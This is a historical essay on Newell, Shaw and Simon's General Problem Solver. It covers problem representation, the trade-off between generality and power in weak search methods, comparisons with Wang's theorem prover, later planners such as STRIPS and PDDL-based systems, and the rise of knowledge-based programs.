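A leaking pipe is an extreme case, but somebody had to put every problem, even one in logic, into GPS's terms before the program could start on it. The claim that a few general methods would suffice depends on this step taking only a short description of each task. Testing that requires first deciding what would make a program general.

A program has *generality*, in the usual sense, if people can describe many kinds of task to it and it will start work on them. Its *power* is how often, how well and how efficiently it solves them. A program can have a lot of one and little of the other. Exhaustive search, for example, accepts almost any task with definite moves and a definite goal, but is impractical for most large problems. Neither word covers a person's ability to read the rules of an unfamiliar board game and begin to play without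 anyone having prepared the game for them.

The name General Problem Solver suggests all of these, but its makers meant something more modest. In his 1963 guide, Newell explained that the name expressed both an "aspiration" that GPS should handle a wide range of tasks and the fact that its organization was "task independent in many respects". Neither reason implies that GPS will solve the tasks well, or that it can take on a new one unaided.

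### How long a short description was

In the same guide, Newell listed roughly how much memory each part of GPS-2-2 took up, which gives a measure of a "short description". The core, which contains the methods and their general vocabulary, took 4,700 words. The description of logic took 2,100, almost half as much as the core. Even missionaries and cannibals, a puzzle about six people crossing a river with one boat and one safety rule, took 900, nearly a fifth as much as the core.

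Much of this was program code, which took up about 900 words of the logic description and 600 of the puzzle's. One routine, for example, carried out the river crossings, because the paired input and output forms that worked for logic could not conveniently express them. The guide's instructions for adding a new subject cover about twenty items, including a ranking of the differences, a list of operators, the table that connects the two, and routines for comparing, reading in and printing objects.

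The figures look worse than they are. GPS-2-2 was built on the assumption that problems fall into large classes that share their facts, operations and heuristics, so someone who had described logic once could pose any number of logic problems. Some of the code was also clerical, such as the routines that convert expressions from one notation to another. But the river puzzle benefits much less from shared descriptions, since its description covers one puzzle and perhaps a few variants. For a program meant to solve many unrelated problems, the amount of code needed for each subject matters most.

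### Eleven tasks

GPS had worked on only three tasks when Ernst began his doctoral research, presumably logic, trigonometry and the river puzzle. In "On the Representations of Problems", an essay in Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science 1966 Research Review* (1966), Newell conceded that the program "has had pretensions of generality". Ernst's study was in effect an experiment on those pretensions. He kept the methods, changed the task, and saw what else he had to change. He got as far as eleven tasks:

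| Task | What the solver must do | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals | Take six people across a river in a two-person boat | 11 crossings |
| Father and sons | Cross in a boat that can carry either the father or both sons | 5 crossings |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move the stack of disks to another peg | 7 moves with three disks, 15 with four |
| Monkey and bananas | Use a box to reach bananas that hang from the ceiling | 4 actions |
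| Three coins | Make all three show the same face in exactly three moves, turning over two coins each time | 3 moves |
| Water jugs | Measure out two gallons with a five-gallon jug and an eight-gallon jug | 4 steps |
| Bridges of Königsberg | Cross each of seven bridges exactly once in a single walk | None exists |
| Integration | Find the integral of a formula | Depends on the formula |
| Theorem proving | Prove a theorem in a logic that includes "all" and "some" | Depends on the theorem |
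| Parsing | Work out the grammatical structure of a sentence | Depends on the sentence |
| Letter series | Continue a series of letters | Depends on the series |

GPS solved ten of them. The exception was the walk over the bridges, which Leonhard Euler had proved impossible in the 18th century, so the failure doesn't count against the program. But his proof relied on an ability GPS lacked, which was finding a new way to describe a problem. Instead of searching through walks, Euler counted the bridges leading to each part of the city. Whenever a walker passes through a part, one bridge leads in and another leads out, so only the parts where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. All four parts of Königsberg had an odd number, so there is no such walk.

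Solving ten out of eleven tasks is good evidence that GPS could accept varied tasks, but much weaker evidence of its power, because the problems were small. Where the table gives a length, the solution takes at most fifteen steps. The tasks were also hand-picked, and nearly all of them have definite objects and legal moves. GPS would have done much worse on tasks picked at random from an office or a kitchen.

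### What GPS needed from each task

To use all its methods, GPS had to be able to do seven things with the description of a task. Newell's essay for Carnegie Institute of Technology lists them:

- *Object comparison*: check whether two objects match, which shows when the problem is solved.
- *Object difference*: identify how two objects differ.
- *Operator application*: apply an operator to get a new object.
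- *Operator difference*: identify what prevents an operator from applying.
- *Desirability selection*: pick the operators that would reduce a given difference.
- *Feasibility selection*: pick the operators that can apply to the present object.
- *Canonization*: recognize that two objects are the same and give them a single name.

Any search program needs object comparison and operator application. The other five requirements are specific to GPS's methods. Newell pointed out that a program with only the two basic requirements would be easy to make general, but "wouldn't be very good". With many more requirements, some tasks might be impossible to describe in a way that met them all. Generality and power therefore conflict even before the search begins, because the more information a method uses about a task, the harder it is to supply that information.

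Ernst kept all seven requirements and changed the inside of GPS until each new task could meet them. Integration was awkward because its goal is any expression without an integral sign, and there are infinitely many of those. The original GPS could only accept a definite expression as its goal, so people would have had to supply the answer. Ernst extended the way people could write goals so that GPS could compare an expression with a general description and find differences between them. A small routine that looked for integral signs would have detected when the problem was solved, but it would not have given GPS a difference to reduce.

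The missionaries and cannibals puzzle required a new kind of operator. The natural way to state its moves is "take x missionaries and y cannibals across", where x and y add up to one or two. This gives five possible boatloads in two directions, or ten moves. The old table of connections linked each difference to particular operators, but this puzzle has only one operator, with blanks to fill in. Ernst had to add processes that chose suitable values for the blanks, and others that worked out why a crossing was impossible. In 1963 the puzzle had needed its own routine to carry out the crossings, but people could now state the move in a general notation that also suited other puzzles about moving things.

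In the same essay, Newell wrote that these additions "did not increase GPS's problem solving power", and only maintained it as the range of tasks grew. This is a mixed result for the general-methods claim. The methods continued to work across eleven tasks, which is more than a sceptic might have expected, but Ernst had to extend the notation for describing tasks as he went along. If every new kind of task requires new notation, then "a few methods plus a short description" leaves out a large part of the work.

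This is why the project became mainly a study of *representation*, the form in which people write down a problem's situations, operators and goal for the program. Ernst and Newell (1967) titled their conference paper *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. Newell reasoned that a problem solver can start only with techniques devised in advance, so whether it can solve a given problem depends on whether somebody can express the problem so that those techniques apply.

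### Eleven crossings

Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river. Their boat holds one or two people, and all six can row. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries, they eat them. This is one shortest solution:

| Crossing | In the boat | Start bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two cannibals over | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal | 2 cannibals |
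| 2 | One cannibal back | 3 missionaries, 2 cannibals | 1 cannibal |
| 3 | Two cannibals over | 3 missionaries | 3 cannibals |
| 4 | One cannibal back | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal | 2 cannibals |
| 5 | Two missionaries over | 1 missionary, 1 cannibal | 2 missionaries, 2 cannibals |
| 6 | One missionary and one cannibal back | 2 missionaries, 2 cannibals | 1 missionary, 1 cannibal |
| 7 | Two missionaries over | 2 cannibals | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal |
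| 8 | One cannibal back | 3 cannibals | 3 missionaries |
| 9 | Two cannibals over | 1 cannibal | 3 missionaries, 2 cannibals |
| 10 | One cannibal back | 2 cannibals | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal |
| 11 | Two cannibals over | Nobody | All six |

The start bank can have zero to three missionaries and zero to three cannibals, and the boat can be on either side. This makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. An arrangement is safe if all the missionaries are on the same bank, or if each bank has equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. Only 20 of the 32 states are safe, and four of those are unreachable. In one of them, all six people are on the start bank while the boat is on the other side. That leaves 16 states, fewer than the three-disk Tower of Hanoi has.

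The sixth crossing is the difficult one, because two of the four people who have reached the far bank must go back. Means-ends analysis can account for ordinary return trips, since somebody has to row the boat back for the next group, but it provides no reason for sending two people. If one missionary goes back, the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on the far bank, and if one cannibal goes back, the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on the start bank. The only safe return trips are the one in the table and the one in which both missionaries go back, which undoes the fifth crossing. So a program that keeps track of earlier positions will find the right move by elimination, even though that move increases the differences between its position and the goal.

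Ernst's later conditions for guaranteed success cannot hold if the differences are simply the missionaries and cannibals who have yet to cross, because the sixth crossing brings back whichever difference GPS ranks as harder. This hardly matters in a puzzle with 16 states. A program that met only the two basic requirements and tried every legal move without repeating a state would also solve it immediately. The five extra requirements made the task harder to describe and saved almost no search on a problem this small.

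### The same puzzle, rewritten

The count of 32 states depends on how the puzzle is represented. If the six people have names, each of them and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2 to the power of 7, or 128 states. Most of these differ only in which missionary or cannibal is where, which doesn't matter to the puzzle. Recording only how many missionaries and cannibals are on each bank removes three-quarters of the states before any search begins.

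Reversing time simplifies the problem further. Any solution run backwards with the two banks swapped is also a solution, so the search can stop when it reaches a position one crossing away from its own mirror image. After the fifth crossing, one missionary and one cannibal are on the start bank and the boat is on the far side. In the mirror image, one missionary and one cannibal are on the far bank and the boat is at the start. The sixth crossing, which looked like a retreat, turns the first position into the second, and crossings seven to eleven repeat the first five in reverse order. In this representation, the search only has to cover five crossings.

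Saul Amarel, a researcher at RCA's laboratories in Princeton, made the best-known study of this kind. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), he took the missionaries and cannibals problem through a series of formulations, each easier to search than the one before, with the later ones requiring little search. He used the problem's symmetry under time reversal and combined several crossings into larger moves.

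Two years earlier, while visiting Carnegie, Amarel had done something similar with logic, and Newell described the work in the Carnegie Institute of Technology review. The task was to prove theorems such as "if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p". Amarel began with a space in which every element is a step in an argument. Sixteen operators work backwards from the theorem, and several usually apply at each point, so the search branches.

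In Amarel's second space, each operator removes one connective, such as "and" or "implies", and does in one step what previously took a sequence of smaller ones. Each application leaves a simpler expression, until only single letters and their negations remain. The theorem is valid if every branch then ends with the conclusion among the suppositions or with some letter supposed both true and false. No guessing is needed, and Newell called the process "an inexorable downhill slide toward a decision". The order of the steps affects only how soon the answer appears.

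This second formulation is close to the one Hao Wang used in his theorem prover, which was much faster than the Logic Theorist. So at least part of Wang's advantage probably came from a better way to write the problem down. This counts against the idea that the right general search methods mattered most in logic, the subject GPS was first applied to.

In the third space, a proof is a diagram of nodes and arrows, and it is complete when certain circuits close. The example theorem needs three circuits. The diagram helps people because they can take it all in "at a glance", but Amarel's operators captured only some of what people see. Newell added that nobody could yet explain how general considerations would lead from the second space to the third. For both the river puzzle and logic, the search became easy because Amarel had an idea about the problem, and that idea did not come from searching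 any space that a program had.

### What a representation makes visible

Newell used a game to show that two versions of a problem can be logically identical and still differ in important ways. Two players take turns drawing from blocks numbered 1 to 9, and the first to hold three blocks that add up to 15 wins. The game is logically identical to tic-tac-toe, because the eight sets of three digits that add up to 15 are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals of the magic square with rows 2 9 4, 7 5 3 and 6 1 8. Newell's essay for Carnegie Institute of Technology gives two more versions, one about blocking roads to towns and one about a horse race.

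A program that examines every line of play does the same amount of work in all four games, and any rule of thumb for one has an exact equivalent in the others, but the rules are easier to discover in some versions. On a board, people can see that the centre square lies on four lines, whereas few would notice at once that 5 belongs to four of the sets that add up to 15. The versions also suggest different extensions, such as larger boards or three dimensions for tic-tac-toe, and a different total or number of blocks for the number game. A program would therefore generalize differently depending on which version it learned from. Newell thought good representations might depend on such special coincidences, which would make a general theory of them very hard to find.

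His other example was a program that could not use the representation its author had used. In the firing squad problem, a long line of identical soldiers must all fire at the same moment, although each can communicate only with his immediate neighbours. Each soldier has only a small, fixed number of states, so he cannot count his position in a long line. The task is to find a table of rules that works for a line of any length. Robert Balzer, a doctoral student at Carnegie, found by hand a minimum-time solution with only eight states per soldier.

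Balzer then wrote programs to search for such tables. An eight-state table can have 512 rules, each with eight possible results, so there are 8 to the power of 512 possible tables, a number with 463 digits. He used the programs to prove that four states are not enough and to find several variants of his eight-state solution. But for the eight-state case, he first had to build much of his own solution into the programs.

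Balzer had thought about signals that travel along the line at different speeds, bounce off the end and meet, rather than searching through tables. In those terms, one decision can settle many rules at once. He built some of this into the programs, such as a state that a soldier never leaves until he fires. But he found no way to give them the most useful idea, a soldier in the middle who divides the line into two halves that can be treated separately.

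Newell concluded from cases like these that all the successes of problem-solving programs up to then had come from an investigator who chose a task, discovered a suitable problem space, and programmed a computer to search it. GPS was one of those successes. Its investigators did not have to write new search methods for each task, but they still had to discover the space.

People, like GPS, rarely invent their own representations. Children solve equations in a notation that took mathematicians centuries to develop, and the wording of the river puzzle already leaves out the weather, the width of the river and everybody's names. If GPS is not general because people supply its problem spaces, one might argue that most students are not general either.

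But a student can start from the words of a problem, whereas GPS had to be given the objects, the operators and the ranked differences. In Newell's model of problem solving, the solver selects a problem space, translates the problem into it, and can switch to another if the search goes badly. GPS did only the search. Its planning method came closest to changing spaces, but its makers had decided which details to leave out.

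### Letting the machine write the description

If the thinking goes into the problem description, the obvious remedy is to have a program write that description. The team had planned since 1959 to have a program work out the table of connections. Ernst's conditions under which GPS is certain to succeed added a definite target for ranking the differences, which was to find an order in which GPS never has to remove the same difference twice.

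Finding a good order takes little work when the list of differences is short. Three differences have only 6 possible orders, and the six kinds of difference in logic have 720. For the three blocks, a program could try all 6. However, one of those three differences is C's place, which the goal does not mention. To make the list, somebody has to pick out C's place as relevant from countless features that are not, such as the colour of the blocks.

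The form of the operators also matters. If an operator is a pair of forms, a program can compare the two to see what changes, but if it is a routine, as the river crossing was in 1963, the program would have to analyse the code to find out what the routine does. Ernst's general notation for moves should have made this easier, because it turned the crossing from code into a statement that another program could inspect. That may be his extensions' most useful contribution to the general-methods claim, although they did not make GPS better at solving problems. Even so, Banerji and Ernst were still looking for the remedy in 1977.

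### A name that promised too much

In 1976 Drew McDermott, then at MIT, published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, in which he attacked bad habits in his own field, including wishful naming. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe, and lead others to believe, that it understands something. McDermott gave GPS as an example. He thought its name had caused needless excitement and that "local-feature-guided network searcher" would have been a better one.

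This describes the methods accurately. The network is the problem space, and the local features are the differences that guide the search. But it leaves out what was unusual about GPS: the same methods searched eleven different networks. A chess program also uses features of each position to search a network, but it cannot integrate a formula. In this respect the word "general" was fair, at least by 1966, and much less so when the program had worked only on logic and trigonometry.

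The complaint has more force against "problem solver". People naturally assume that a program that solves problems starts from the problem as they would meet it, but GPS started from a problem that a researcher had already analysed. Newell did not ignore this limitation. Simon recalls in his memoir of Newell (National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs*, 1997) that after the early programs Newell concentrated increasingly on finding and overcoming whatever kept them from growing into a wholly general theory of the mind.

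In December of the same year, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie described GPS more modestly, as a program for "solving a variety of puzzle tasks using a single set of general methods". The thesis, Rychener's *Production Systems as a Programming Language for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (1976), grew out of long discussions with Newell. Rychener rebuilt GPS from scratch in a language of condition-action rules. He did the same for several other well-known programs, including one that solved algebra story problems and one that conversed about toy blocks, and each needed its own set of rules.

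## Power: why general methods search too much

The second step of the argument behind GPS was that a few methods can control the search in every task, even where a full search would be too large to finish. The eleven tasks were too small to test this. In the early years of AI, researchers had preferred single hard tasks such as chess and theorem proving. Newell recalled in 1983 that small puzzles like the monkey and bananas would have seemed insignificant in those years but became respectable in the mid-1960s, when researchers cared more about understanding common sense than about power.

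### Weak methods

Newell dealt with power in a 1969 chapter on ill-structured problems, the subject of the 1957 speech. He now described them as the problems for which only *weak methods* are available, meaning methods that need little information about a task and therefore apply to many. These are the main ones:

| Weak method | How it works | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Generate-and-test | Produces candidates until one passes a test | A source of candidates and a test |
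| Hill climbing | Moves from one candidate to a better one nearby | Also a way to find neighbours and compare them |
| Heuristic search | Builds a solution step by step, with rules of thumb to choose each step | Operators and the rules of thumb |
| Means-ends analysis | Chooses an operator that reduces a difference from the goal | Operators, ranked differences and the links between them |

Bennett and Dietterich, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, describe Newell's chapter as a plan for a theory in which every method is an improvement on generate-and-test. They tried to develop the theory by moving information out of the test and into the generator. For example, if a safe's combination is three numbers from 0 to 99, there are a million possibilities, and with a well-made safe a burglar can only try them one by one. If the lock clicks whenever one of the numbers is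 right, the burglar can find each number separately, with at most 300 tries in total. The click reveals part of the test early enough to guide the choice of candidates.

The same change makes a method less general. A program can solve x + 3 = 8 by trying whole numbers in turn, and it can solve many other equations if someone changes only the test. Algebra turns the generator into one that produces only 5, which needs no test but no longer solves other equations. Bennett and Dietterich derived several weak methods this way, including heuristic search, though they sometimes had to reformulate the problem as well. They worked by hand, but they mention other researchers' programs that made some of these kinds of changes automatically.

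*On Generality and Problem Solving*, by Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, includes two statements about how generality relates to power. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, had written in 1968 that "a kind of 'law of nature'" makes a program less powerful the more general it is, and more powerful the more task-specific information it has. He based this on common sense and the programs that existed. Newell's reason, given in 1969, was that every condition added to a problem statement "is one more item that can be exploited in finding the solution".

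Newell's reason explains why a specialised method *can* be more powerful, but the extra information doesn't always help. GPS required five more things from each task than a plain search needs, and on the river puzzle these saved almost no work. It is also easy to write a narrow program that performs badly. The trade-off between generality and power is best understood as a limit on the best available methods, and even then it doesn't specify how much power is lost for a given amount of generality.

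Feigenbaum and his colleagues ran into this problem with DENDRAL, a Stanford program that works out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. It began as a generate-and-test program, in which one part produced every chemically plausible structure for a formula and another predicted the measurements each would give. There are 75 ways to build a molecule without rings from ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogens. With one oxygen atom added there are 989, and with a single nitrogen instead of the oxygen there are 1,238. They reported that the procedure failed because the generator produced too many structures and the test took too much computation.

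They then tried using the general theory of the measurements to check partly built structures, so that the program could abandon bad ones early. This failed too. The check was slow, and it worked best on the ends of a molecule, which the generator reached last because it started at the centre and built outwards. Specialised rules did work. The team estimated that, for one family of molecules, the rules made the program up to thirty thousand times faster.

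### What a subgoal is worth

If every situation offers ten moves and the solution is ten moves long, there are 10^10, or ten billion, possible sequences. A computer that checks a million a second would need nearly three hours to try them all.

Suppose the program is given one situation that the solution passes through halfway. It can then search for a five-move path from the start to that situation and another from there to the goal. Each search covers 10^5 sequences, so the total is 2 × 10^5, which takes a fifth of a second. One correct subgoal makes the search 50,000 times smaller. If the program were given the right situation after every move, it would need to try only 10 × 10 = 100 moves.

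This is why Newell, Shaw and Simon put so much faith in subgoals. The arithmetic is right, but the whole saving depends on knowing which halfway situation to aim for. Five moves can lead to as many as 100,000 different situations. If only one of them lies on a solution and the program picks blindly, it will try about 50,000 of them on average. Each try takes 2 × 10^5 sequences, so the total is 10^10, the size of the original search.

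A program doesn't have to be certain, though. If its guesses are right one time in ten, it needs about ten attempts, or two million sequences, which is still 5,000 times fewer than ten billion. GPS uses differences to make such guesses. How well this works depends on how often the largest difference suggests a situation that is on the way to the goal. That rate varies with the task and with the differences that people listed, and GPS's three methods don't guarantee a good one.

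Another way to save work is to discard moves. A rule of thumb that correctly rejects half the moves in every situation leaves 5^10 sequences of ten moves, about ten million, which is a thousandth of the original number. But for a solution of twenty moves it leaves about 95 trillion, which would take three years to search at a million a second. The improved program can search about fourteen moves deep in the time the unaided one takes to search ten. Running the unaided program on a computer 10,000 times as fast would also add four moves. Such rules postpone the combinatorial explosion, but a program needs subgoals or a better representation to escape it.

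In their Turing lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) wrote that intelligence in a system with limited resources "consists in making wise choices of what to do next". This definition leaves open whether the wisdom comes from a general method, from facts about the task, or from looking further ahead. According to Newell, successful chess programs by 1975 examined a million positions for each move they made. A chess position offers roughly 35 legal moves, so a million positions is not quite enough to try everything four moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Pruning lines that cannot affect the choice can at best about double that depth.

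### Hao Wang's theorem prover

In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang used a computer at IBM's Poughkeepsie laboratory to prove the theorems that the Logic Theorist had worked on. He took his method from results that logicians had published since the 1930s. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) describes a program with eleven rules: two for each of the five connectives, such as "and" and "implies", and one for recognizing when a line of reasoning is finished.

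In effect, the program proves a theorem by trying to make it false and failing. Theorem 2.45 states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. For this to fail, "not (P or Q)" would have to be true and "not P" false. The first condition makes P and Q both false, and the second makes P true. P cannot be both true and false, so the theorem holds. As in Amarel's second version of logic, each rule removes one connective. The program always takes the leftmost one, so it is bound to finish. If a line of reasoning ends without a contradiction, the program has found a counterexample.

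| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| First 52 theorems | Proved 38 | Proved all 52 in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | 12 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Gave up after 23 minutes | About 6 seconds |

Wang's program proved more than 200 theorems in about 37 minutes. It spent less than three of those minutes on the proofs and most of the rest on reading and printing. Wang used an IBM 704, which carried out perhaps three times as many instructions a second as JOHNNIAC, so the hardware explains only a small part of the 240-fold difference on theorem 2.45.

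Wang expected people to call the comparison unfair, since the two approaches had little in common. He answered that there is no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, but Newell, Shaw and Simon had "failed even to kill the chicken". He also thought it unfair to argue for heuristics by comparing them with a particularly slow algorithm, when his own algorithm took less than a quarter of a second on theorem 2.45.

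AI researchers replied that the aim had been to find out how people solve such problems. Newell describes this reply as denying that the research aimed at the fullest possible analysis of the task. Martin Davis, a logician who wrote theorem provers himself in the 1950s, thinks that both sides had a point (*The Early History of Automated Deduction*, 2001). In his view, Wang did not quite understand that the Logic Theorist's designers weren't trying to build an efficient prover, but they had invited the criticism by giving the impression that their very slow algorithm was the only alternative. Davis suspects they did not know that Emil Post's work of 1921 already contained a simple way to turn a truth table, which checks a formula by trying every combination of true and false, into a proof in the style of *Principia Mathematica*.

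The reply defends the Logic Theorist as a model of human thinking, since a student who has never heard of Wang's rules does search for proofs by trial and error. It doesn't support the claim about general methods, which is about solving problems. The team had started with logic, and a program built on specific knowledge of logic beat their general approach by a wide margin. However, Wang's rules can't solve a river-crossing puzzle, and he relied on decades of other people's mathematics to write them.

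Knowing the subject does not always produce a fast algorithm either. In 1954, Davis programmed a procedure that can determine whether any statement about the addition of whole numbers is true. It was so slow that he later described its great triumph as proving that the sum of two even numbers is even. For the richer logic that includes "all" and "some", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved that no algorithm can decide every statement. Wang himself thought that heuristics should be discussed in cases like these, where no efficient algorithm exists.

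Logicians then made their own attempt at a general method. In 1965, J. A. Robinson published *resolution*, a single rule of inference that is enough, in principle, to prove any valid statement in the richer logic. In its simplest case, the rule takes "A or B" and "not-A or C" and concludes "B or C". It is easy to program and needs no separate procedure for the simple logic of the Logic Theorist. But Davis notes that unguided resolution could easily produce many thousands of expressions without reaching a proof. Researchers soon added strategies for choosing which expressions to combine first. In their Turing lecture, Newell and Simon note that a few runs are enough to reveal that a theorem prover has not overcome the combinatorial explosion "in the way hoped for".

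Davis also observes that the most successful theorem provers eventually combined ideas from both camps. Many of them used methods from the Logic Theorist, such as working backwards from the theorem, creating useful subproblems and looking for substitutions that make two expressions match.

### Two limits on every method

Wang's program and DENDRAL are only two cases, so a defender of GPS could answer that nobody had yet found the right general methods. Mathematicians have since proved two results that apply to all methods, including ones nobody has invented.

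Tom Bylander's 1994 result concerns a simple form of planning in which a situation is a list of facts, each true or false. An operator can apply only when certain facts hold, and it makes some facts true and others false. A problem with 20 facts has about a million possible situations. A problem with 300 facts has more possible situations than there are atoms in the observable universe, although its description still fits on a few pages.

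Bylander proved that deciding whether such a problem has a solution is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows only moderately with the length of the problem. A problem in the class is complete if a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve all the others. Almost no computer scientist believes such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't. Bylander's result holds even if each operator depends on only two facts and changes only two. Sometimes even writing down the answer takes too much work. The Tower of Hanoi with 60 disks has a short description, but its shortest solution takes more than 10^18 moves.

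So the claim that a few methods can control *any* search is almost certainly false, if controlling a search means finishing it in a reasonable time. But Bylander's result is about the worst cases, and it doesn't show how many of the problems people care about are that hard. It also applies to programs full of expert knowledge, because no amount of expertise makes one program fast on every problem of this form. An expert can still recognize a particular family of problems and use its structure, as the recipe for the Tower of Hanoi does.

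In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published their *no-free-lunch theorems* about methods that search for the best of many options by trying one at a time and learning only its score. All such methods that never try the same option twice do equally well on average across all possible ways of assigning scores to options.

A small example shows why. Four closed boxes stand in a row, each containing a number from 1 to 10, and a player may open two and keep the higher number. One player opens the first box, then opens its neighbour if the number is high and the furthest box if it is not. Another opens boxes at random. Averaged over all 10,000 ways to fill the boxes, both players get the same result, because knowing the number in one box does not help predict the others. Even hill climbing does no better on this average than a method that always moves towards lower scores.

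The theorem rules out a method that is better than all others on every kind of problem. But real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. In most of the 10,000 fillings, neighbouring boxes have nothing in common, whereas neighbouring points on a real hillside have similar heights. Regular fillings become rarer as boxes are added. With 1,000 boxes there are 10^1000 fillings, and fewer than one in 10^500 of them has a description shorter than 500 digits. Any problem that a person can explain in a few sentences therefore belongs to a tiny and very regular minority, and the theorem does not establish how methods compare on that minority.

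GPS could also inspect the form of its operators to see what they would change, whereas these methods can only try options and read off a score. So the no-free-lunch theorems show that the general-methods claim depends on the problems people care about sharing enough structure for a few methods to exploit, but they do not refute the claim.

Wang found some evidence that real problems are easier than the worst cases. He had expected to need his full method for the part of *Principia Mathematica* that uses "all" and "some", but every theorem there turned out to belong to a simple class that an algorithm can decide. Davis quotes his conclusion that, even in a rich domain, the theorems people prove mostly use "a very small portion of the available resources". However, Wang used a specialised method to exploit this regularity.

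### From GPS to today's planners

Research on *automated planning*, in which a program finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, tested GPS's idea most directly. In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a planner for Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. They took means-ends analysis from GPS but described operators differently, giving each one a list of facts that must hold before it can apply, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. An operator leaves all other facts unchanged.

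This notation made GPS's table of connections unnecessary. If the goal is for a box to be in a certain room, STRIPS looks for operators that add a fact of that kind. The GPS team had hoped since 1959 to automate the table, and with STRIPS's lists this takes only a simple comparison between the goal and the facts each operator adds. STRIPS still had trouble with the order in which to tackle the differences, as in the three-block problem known as Sussman's anomaly.

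Earl Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS (1974) dealt with part of this problem. It gave each condition a level of importance and first made a plan that satisfied only the most important ones, such as which room the robot had to be in. It then added the less important conditions level by level, with details like standing next to the right door coming late. People had chosen which details GPS's planning method dropped, but ABSTRIPS needed only a rough ranking from a person, which it adjusted partly by checking whether a short plan could achieve each condition. On longer problems, ABSTRIPS searched far less than STRIPS.

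Planners of the late 1990s did without the person's ranking. Drew McDermott, who had mocked the name of GPS in 1976, helped pioneer the approach with a 1996 paper on a heuristic for means-ends analysis in planning, and Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, among others, developed it further. These planners estimate the distance to the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, in which operators add facts but never delete any. A block that has moved then counts as being in both places, and a space that was clear stays clear. Bylander had shown that finding some plan is easy when operators delete nothing and require only that certain facts be true.

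Sussman's anomaly shows how this helps. C is on A, B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. There are three legal first moves. For each, the table gives the number of further moves that the easier version of the problem would need:

| First move | Moves still needed in the easier version |
|---|---|
| C to the table | 2 |
| C onto B | 3 |
| B onto C | 3 |

The planner correctly moves C to the table. Putting B on C then lowers the estimate to 1, while every other move leaves it at 2 or more, so the planner correctly does that next. The last move puts A on B. Somebody had to rank C's place first for GPS, but this program gets the same result from the descriptions of the moves. Its calculation works in the same way for any problem in this notation, including one with ten blocks, which have nearly 59 million possible arrangements compared with 13 for three blocks.

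The estimate can also be far too low. In the usual description of the Tower of Hanoi, each disk rests on a larger disk or on a peg. With ten disks, the easier version takes only ten moves, because each disk moves once and the smaller disks still count as stacked on the larger ones. The real puzzle takes 1,023. The estimate therefore gives a planner little guidance for most of the puzzle, and with many disks the search is nearly blind.

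Since 1998, researchers have compared planners in international competitions. A committee led by McDermott designed a common notation for them, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The planner contains nothing about the particular subject. It reads one file that describes the actions and another that gives the starting situation and the goal. Jörg Hoffmann's FF, which did very well in the 2000 competition, and Malte Helmert and Silvia Richter's Fast Downward, which won a main category in 2004, both rely on general heuristics. On tasks such as delivering parcels by truck and plane, planners of this kind find plans with hundreds of steps, while GPS's puzzles needed at most fifteen.

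Other researchers, beginning with Henry Kautz and Bart Selman, translated planning problems into formulas of propositional logic, the simple logic that the Logic Theorist had worked on. They then used general programs that search for a way to make a formula true. Many of these programs descend from a procedure that Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland developed between 1958 and 1962. A method developed by logicians thus came to solve the kind of task that the GPS team had designed its own method for.

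This is the best evidence for the second step of the argument behind GPS. The same few methods control large searches in many subjects, on problems their programmers did not have in mind. They need more computing power and much better heuristics than GPS had, and a person must still write the problem description in PDDL. They also fail on some problems with short descriptions, as Bylander's result predicts.

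Feigenbaum's inverse relationship shows up in the competitions too. In 2000 and 2002, the organizers let some teams give their planners advice about each subject, and the best of these planners solved larger problems much faster than the fully automatic ones. For stacking blocks, a typical piece of advice was never to put a block on a tower that the planner will later have to take apart.

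## Knowledge: the turn to expertise in the 1970s

The advice about towers helps only with stacking blocks, yet planners that had such advice beat planners that relied on general heuristics alone. More than thirty years earlier, researchers at Stanford had drawn a larger lesson from cases like this. They chose narrow subjects, such as interpreting the output of a laboratory instrument or choosing antibiotics, and gave a program as much of a specialist's knowledge as they could. A few of these programs did about as well as the specialists. That is hard to reconcile with the third step of the argument behind GPS, that what differs between tasks fits in a short description.

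### A weak principle and a strong one

The *knowledge principle* is the thesis that a program's competence comes mainly from its domain knowledge, not its reasoning method. It came out of work on DENDRAL, the Stanford program that infers molecular structures. According to Stanford's catalogue, the 1971 paper by Feigenbaum and colleagues was the first publication of the generalization "knowledge is power" and was based on a 1968 talk.

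In its weak form, the principle is only that knowledge helps, which hardly anyone disputes. Even the GPS team expected their program to spend most of its effort discovering special rules for each subject. When Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck presented the idea to the public in the 1980s, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books mocked it as the discovery that a computer meant to act in the real world would do better if it knew something about that world.

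The strong form of the argument for knowledge is that the reasoning method hardly matters. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that programs "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor", and that their performance depends only very secondarily on how general and powerful their inference method is. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, a retrospective by members of the project, stated the view that specific knowledge will be enough even with a simple inference method.

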